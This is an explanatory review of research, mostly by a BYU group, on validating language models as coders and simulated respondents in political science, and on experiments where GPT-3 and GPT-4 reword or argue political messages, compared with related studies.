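Nor does a success carry over to the next task. Political scientists can normally adopt a statistical method by citing the paper that proved its properties. Argyle and colleagues say that this does not work for language models, at least for now, and that every study using one needs its own validation. They propose two ways to include it in a preregistration, the public record of a plan that researchers file before a study begins:

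- The researchers finish validating first, then register the model, settings and prompts along with the results of the check. This suits short projects.
- They register the standard that the model must meet and choose the model and prompt later. This suits long projects, during which a company may change or withdraw a model.

The published article should state the target of inference early and give evidence that the model worked as intended in the study itself. It should also report the exact model, the date and means of access, the settings and the full prompts. A supplement should summarize the alternatives the researchers tried. Argyle and colleagues want failed attempts published too, so that other teams do not waste money repeating them.

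BYU SAIL's advice on writing prompts, *Prompting Practices for (Social) Scientists*, compares prompting to telling a person how to do a task, because both can be worded in many ways and nobody can be sure of the response. It calls the prompt by far the most important influence on whether a model does what the user wants.

### GPT-3 as a coder of text

An earlier study by the group shows how these rules work in practice. In political science, coding a text means assigning it to categories, slow work that student assistants often do. In *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models*, Rytting, Sorensen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 for this. They gave it a prompt containing an instruction, a few labeled examples and the new text, and took the most probable next token as its answer. The percentages below show how often each coder agreed with an existing human label.

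| Texts | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 326 summaries of congressional hearings, 21 topics | 60% | 55%, 63% and 66% for three people |
| 560 *New York Times* headlines, 28 topics | 55% | 45%, 51%, 57% and 59% for four people |
| Short political statements, populist or not | 79% | 86% for a classifier trained on 3,000 labeled texts |

The fourth set of texts was the four-word lists describing Democrats and Republicans, some written by people and some by GPT-3. These had no established labels, so the group tested whether GPT-3's codes made a team of human coders more consistent. The codes clearly improved consistency for positivity and mentions of social groups, and slightly improved it for extremity and policy issues. They reduced it for personality traits.

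Rytting and colleagues judged GPT-3 by how well it agreed with human coders. It met that standard on the hearings and headlines, where it fell within the range of the people hired. On populism, they compared it with two intensively trained coders, and adding GPT-3 lowered the agreement score from 0.81 to 0.77. GPT-3 also trailed the classifier by seven points on populism, so the paper's conclusion that models code as accurately as existing methods is too generous there. However, GPT-3 needed only four labeled examples, so it may still have been the better choice for a small project.

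The prompt clearly caused one of the failures. GPT-3 did much worse when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it chose between words such as "extreme" and "moderate", and spelling out the answer ("Yes, mentions personality or character traits") helped. The result on traits doesn't fit any of the four causes as well, because the human coders barely agreed with one another (correlations of only 0.07 to 0.08), which left almost no shared standard for the model to match. Researchers should therefore check how well human coders agree before they attribute a poor result to the model.

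The finding also affects the group's first study, which used the same coders' ratings to find that GPT-3 mentioned traits somewhat less often than people did. If the coders made similar mistakes on both sets of lists, those mistakes could have made the difference look smaller than it was.

GPT-3 coded social groups well but traits badly in the same texts, with almost the same prompt, so success on one task does not guarantee success on another. The study already met many of the reporting standards the group would later ask of others. It printed its prompts and described variations that made little difference, with accuracy staying between 50% and 57% across many changes of format.

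### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

A model can agree closely with human coders and still distort a statistical analysis that uses its labels. Suppose 30% of Democrats' bills and 20% of Republicans' bills concern health, a difference of 10 points. One model wrongly adds 4% of all Democrats' bills to the health category and wrongly leaves out 4% of all Republicans' bills. It labels 96% of bills correctly, but its labels give 34% and 16%, a difference of 18 points. Another model misses health bills equal to 10% of each party's total. It labels only 90% of bills correctly, but its labels give 20% and 10%, the correct difference.

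What counts is whether the errors are related to the thing under study. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, a paper they revised in December 2025, write this for a regression as

β = β* + λ

where β* is the estimate that careful human labels would give, β is the estimate from the model's labels, and λ is what a regression of the model's errors on the same variables would give. In the example, λ is 8 points for the first model and zero for the second. As with mixed survey samples, a researcher can estimate λ by having people label a random part of the texts, then subtract it.

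The three economists, Ludwig and colleagues, demand more than the BYU group does. Argyle and colleagues accept anything from an expert's reading of the output to a large numerical test, depending on the study. Ludwig and colleagues require human labels whenever a model measures something for a later analysis, and they want researchers to use those labels both to approve the model and to correct the result. They likewise treat simulated survey respondents as a supplement to real answers. In the January 2025 version of their paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they called their requirements stringent.

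Their tests suggest that the correction requires a manageable number of human labels. They drew samples of 5,000 congressional bills and used human labels for only 250 bills in each. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased and, on average, more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Using 125 labels gave similar results. Without correction, changing the model or the prompt often changed the size of an estimate and sometimes its sign. The models included GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, so the problem is not limited to models from GPT-3's generation.

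When a study uses a model to predict outcomes, the group also requires that the test material not have been in the model's training data. Given the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, GPT-4o could finish 344 word for word, and telling it to ignore later information hardly helped. The hearings and headlines that Rytting and colleagues used came from public datasets, so GPT-3 may also have seen some of them before.

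Lyman and colleagues used GPT-4o to code their replies and checked its coding on 450 of them. Agreement among three people was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and 0.73 with GPT-4o included. These figures are reassuring, but because they cover all the replies together, they don't show whether GPT-4o made more mistakes on replies from aligned models than on those from base models. Such mistakes would not easily explain the largest gaps, such as 1% against 40% for moralizing.

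Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels made by language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published research with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both human labels and the models' labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real difference.

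"Wrong" here means that the two sets of labels disagreed about whether a difference was statistically significant, or about its direction. Many errors occurred close to the significance threshold, where small changes can flip a result, so 31% overstates how often a model gets the substance badly wrong. It is still far too high for researchers to rely on uncorrected labels. Errors were no less likely on tasks where human coders strongly agreed.

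The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. This partly conflicts with the view of prompts in SAIL, although Baumann and colleagues compared only reasonable prompts and SAIL also covers bad ones. Despite the small average effect, a dishonest researcher could have picked among the models and a handful of prompts to produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

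This finding matters for the group's second form of preregistration, which leaves the prompt open. That form is safe if researchers choose the prompt by its agreement with human labels and before they see the study's result. If they can see the result first, each new prompt they try gives them another chance to get the answer they hoped for. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested.

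Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic than Ludwig and colleagues about correction. Correction brought false positives down to the expected level, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, false positives were about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. The two papers differ partly because Ludwig and colleagues measured how close an estimate came to the truth, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether it reached significance. A corrected estimate can be closer to the truth and still too uncertain to detect a small effect. How many texts people should label therefore depends on the size of the effect a researcher hopes to find.

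### Work on shared standards

Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers on using models to label data. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address validation. Argyle and colleagues counted 10 papers using generative AI at the American Political Science Association's 2023 annual meeting and more than 100 a year later. *AI All The Way Down* (2026) describes tools designed to carry out the whole research process, from finding a question to writing the report, and the growing use of AI to review the results.

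Lyman and colleagues had proposed that social scientists build a shared collection of tests, like the one with more than 200 tasks that computer scientists use. Gubler, Argyle and Busby raised the issue with other political scientists in September 2025, when they helped organize APSA's *Validation and Generative AI in Political Science Working Group* in Vancouver. Its aims included common rules for disclosure, replication and the evaluation of models. A roundtable in New Orleans followed on January 17, 2026. BYU SAIL wrote in its announcement, *SPSA 2026*, that researchers still lacked agreed practices, which left reviewers and funders unsure how to judge such work. In July, Desai (2026) still found validation inconsistent and limited in *Validating LLMs in social science*, even in studies whose main results depended on a model's measurements.

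## AI as an aid to political conversation and a test of persuasion

The group has also run experiments in which people read text written by a language model and give their own answers. The conclusions are about these people, not the model.

### Rewording an argument about guns

Trained moderators can teach people to listen better during political arguments, but they reach few of those who argue online. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested whether GPT-3 could give similar help inside a live chat. The four core members of the group wrote the paper with Christopher Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, and others, and it appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The experiment ran in October 2022:

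1. The survey firm Bovitz recruited 1,574 Americans, who said whether gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict.
2. A chat platform paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave one of the other two answers.
3. A random draw decided which pairs would have an AI assistant. In those pairs only one person received it, after a short tutorial.
4. The assistant stepped in at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, whatever the message said.
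5. GPT-3 offered three new versions of the message. One restated the partner's point, one validated the partner's right to a different view ("I can see you care a lot about this issue") and one was simply more polite.
6. The writer could send any of the three, edit them or keep the original.
7. After the chat, both people answered a survey.

The Daily Universe gives an example from someone who favors stricter laws:

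> **Before:** "guns are a stain on democracy"
>
> **After:** "I understand that you value guns"

According to the paper, participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. But its analysis of the wording counts 899 original messages that participants replaced, exactly half of 1,798, so the true acceptance rate is unclear.

The survey measured conversation quality with five questions, such as whether people felt "heard and understood" by their partner. Four more questions measured democratic reciprocity, political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's term for the willingness to let political opponents hold and argue for their views in public. These questions were about opponents on gun policy in general, not just the chat partner. The table compares people whose chats included at least one suggestion with people in equally long chats that had no assistant.

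| | Partner of the person with the assistant | Person with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | up 4 points | no clear gain |
| Democratic reciprocity | up 2.5 points, and about 6 in chats with four or more suggestions | up by nearly as much as the partner |
| Views on gun policy | no extra change | no extra change |

The partner gained most because the rewordings were meant to make the partner feel understood. Reciprocity also rose among the people with the assistant, which is harder to explain because their partners were not coached to do the same for them. Choosing a respectful sentence may affect the person who sends it, but the experiment could not test this.

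Views on guns shifted slightly in all the conversations, and the assistant did not add to the shift. Argyle and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggests that AI can improve a conversation without pushing people toward a position.

### What the chat experiment leaves uncertain

Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length. Comparing chats of equal length is fair if the assistant did not influence who stayed, and the paper reports several tests that support this assumption. The larger effect in longer chats is less certain because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of suggestions. The rise from 2.5 to 6 points may be partly due to differences between people who keep talking to an opponent and people who leave.

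The main outcomes were also self-reported right after the chat. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect, which they took to mean that people would need continuing help.

The researchers also decided what counted as a better message. They chose the three techniques and defined quality as feeling understood and respected, whereas many scholars of deliberation also consider the rigor of the arguments and evidence. Under the researchers' definition, rewording can remove an argument and still count as an improvement. In the example above, the original message harshly criticizes guns and the replacement doesn't criticize them. The group checked that rewording left the mix of topics unchanged, but this check could not have caught the missing argument because both versions are about guns. People had some protection because they could reject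 or edit a suggestion.

The assistant did not check facts either. Busby told The Daily Universe that the group had worked hard to keep it from changing anyone's political stance, "which means that we didn't correct any misinformation". A polite message containing a false claim could therefore count as an improvement.

### Do tailoring and dialogue persuade?

In May 2024 the group turned to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. The schools experiment was mainly about how far government and parents should control the political and social views that teachers bring into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position.

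The experiments tested two well-known ideas. The first is that tailoring a message to the recipient's background and values, which campaigns call microtargeting, makes it more persuasive. The second, from a psychological theory called the Elaboration Likelihood Model, is that people who think hard about an argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. Conversation should encourage such thinking because people have to respond.

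These ideas are hard to test with human persuaders, who vary in charm and skill and may change their arguments along with their approach. GPT-4 could deliver each approach to hundreds of people in a similar tone:

| Treatment | What GPT-4 did | Knew the person's background |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | gave one argument | no |
| Tailored message | gave one argument | yes |
| Direct persuasion | argued over six turns | yes |
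| Motivational interview | asked questions over six turns, without adding arguments | yes |

Motivational interviewing is a counseling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected it to work best and the generic message to work worst, with the other two between them in the order shown in the table. Two control groups read or chatted about board games.

The group checked GPT-4's texts by comparing them across treatments. The style differed clearly, but one-sentence summaries of the main arguments were very similar. A difference in results would therefore probably not be due to one treatment having better arguments.

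Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after treatment. The treatments moved their answers by 0.05 to 0.08 units out of a possible 2, or 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Every treatment had a significant effect except the motivational interview on immigration. Support for a candidate who shared GPT-4's position rose by similar amounts.

The treatments did not rank in the expected order. Neither tailoring nor dialogue clearly outperformed the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest treatment. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments, so they could have missed smaller ones.

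A programming error in the immigration study sent all neutral participants a message favoring more immigration, instead of splitting them between the two sides. This affected just over a quarter of the sample. The schools study did not have the error and gave much the same result, so the error probably does not explain the findings.

Persuasion did little to increase democratic reciprocity. Reciprocity rose significantly only in the two kinds of conversation about schools, where GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of different views. On immigration, people moved closer to their opponents' position without respecting them more, whereas the gun experiment had increased respect without bringing positions closer. If polarization is partly contempt for the other side, persuading people on policy won't necessarily reduce it.

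### A larger British study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reached a different conclusion about dialogue in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Their team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,681 in the US | 76,977 in the UK |
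| Issues | 2 | 707 |
| Models used to compare messages with dialogue | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Length of dialogue | six turns, a few minutes at most | seven turns and nine minutes on average |
| Effect of a single message | roughly 2.5 to 4 points | 6.1 and 6.9 points |
| Extra effect of dialogue | no clear gain | 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Extra effect of tailoring | no clear gain | 0.4 points |

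The two studies' results on tailoring are consistent. A gain of 0.4 points is far too small for the BYU experiments to have detected, and too small to matter much to a campaign.

Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result on dialogue "contrasts sharply" with smaller studies, citing the BYU paper. The contrast is less sharp in relative terms. In Britain, the effect of dialogue was about 50% larger than that of a single message. The same proportional increase on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be 1.25 to 2 points, close to the smallest difference the BYU group could reliably detect. Limited precision probably does not fully explain the contrast, though, because the single message did better than the conversation in some of the BYU comparisons.

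Another likely reason is the amount of information people received. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most successful, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the plain instruction. That resembles the BYU result for motivational interviewing, which also began with listening and barred GPT-4 from adding arguments.

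The British study compared a 200-word message with a nine-minute conversation, which probably contained many more facts. The BYU conversations were shorter, and GPT-4 was told to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. If dialogue persuades mainly by leaving room for more evidence, it had less chance to do so in the BYU experiments. Those experiments are therefore better evidence about whether taking part in a conversation is itself persuasive, while the British study is a better guide to how persuasive a chatbot can be.

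It is harder to explain why all the effects were smaller in the BYU experiments. Everyone in those experiments started neutral or opposed to GPT-4's position, and in Britain people who initially disagreed moved more than average. The BYU effects should therefore have been larger, if anything. The choice of issues may account for some of the gap. Immigration and school politics are unusually divisive in the United States, while the British study covered hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar. Differences between the models may also have contributed. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison, apparently because of differences in their later training.

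In the British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. That figure is not directly comparable with the results of the gun chats, because the BYU group followed those up only after nearly three months.

More persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary for *Science*, Argyle (2025) wrote that the democratic ideal of persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

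The BYU messages gave no sign of which political side they came from, but outside an experiment people may suspect a chatbot of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversations 28% less effective at correcting the misconception.

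### Better replies without changed minds

The gun experiment relied on what people said about their conversations. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, looked at what people wrote. They asked about 3,300 party supporters in the US and UK to state a position on an issue that mattered to them. ChatGPT then wrote a counterargument, varying at random whether it:

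- used evidence or emotion
- was respectful or rude
- showed willingness to compromise
- mentioned a party.

A high-quality reply had to be respectful, avoid partisan attacks and either give a proper reason or show willingness to compromise. Respect raised the chance of such a reply by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. Leaving out party labels added another four or five. The estimated share of high-quality replies was 47% with all four and 24% with none. Among the roughly 300 people who received exactly these two versions, the observed shares were 47% and 29%.

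This supports the idea behind the BYU assistant, that changing one person's wording can improve the other person's behavior. Courtesy and evidence both helped, which suggests that the assistant left something out. The style of the counterargument did not change people's positions, and neither had the assistant. But everyone in the study by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues read a counterargument, so the result concerns the style of argument and does not conflict with the finding that AI arguments persuade.

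In both of these studies, the text people read appeared to come from another person. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) instead made AI agents participants in group discussions. Over four days, 221 students wrote in nine online threads on light subjects such as holiday meals and football. Some threads contained only people, while others included either a generic AI agent or agents with invented personal backgrounds.

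| | People only | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Average similarity of human posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard", from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The fall in unanswered posts is almost automatic, because the agents replied to about 70% of participants. The more interesting result is that human posts were less similar to each other, which means people wrote about more varied things, although nine threads is a small sample. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that quick replies keep people in a discussion, but the share who posted again hardly changed.

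People felt more heard only with the generic agent, which asked more questions. In those threads they also replied to one another about a quarter less often than in threads without AI, so some of the feeling of being heard may have come from the agent rather than from other people. That would matter in politics, where the BYU group wants people to feel heard by their opponents. The students had no political disagreement to overcome, so the study cannot show whether an AI participant would help opponents get along.

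### Coaching and artificial voices

An assistant that rewrites messages helps only while people are using it, and the effects of the gun chats had disappeared within three months. Busby and his colleagues have since worked on training people to handle disagreement themselves. He is first author of "Productive Disagreement as a Skill: AI-Supported Training for Political Conversations", which SAIL listed for a 2026 workshop of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA). His co-authors are Argyle, Gubler, Wingate, Alex Lyman and the BYU student Parker Davis. The lab also lists a related project on AI tools that coach people through divisive political discussions. A fair test of coaching would have to follow people into later conversations without the AI, because the confidence they feel right after practice could fade as the earlier effects did.

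Two other projects use speech, which the group's earlier experiments did not. "The Sound of Persuasion" uses AI-generated voices to study how a speaker's apparent gender affects political persuasion, including when the speaker's views go against gender stereotypes. A pilot study varies gender, race and accent to test how they affect a voice's credibility and warmth. A researcher would struggle to change only one of these features with human speakers. SAIL lists the coaching and voice projects as works in progress.
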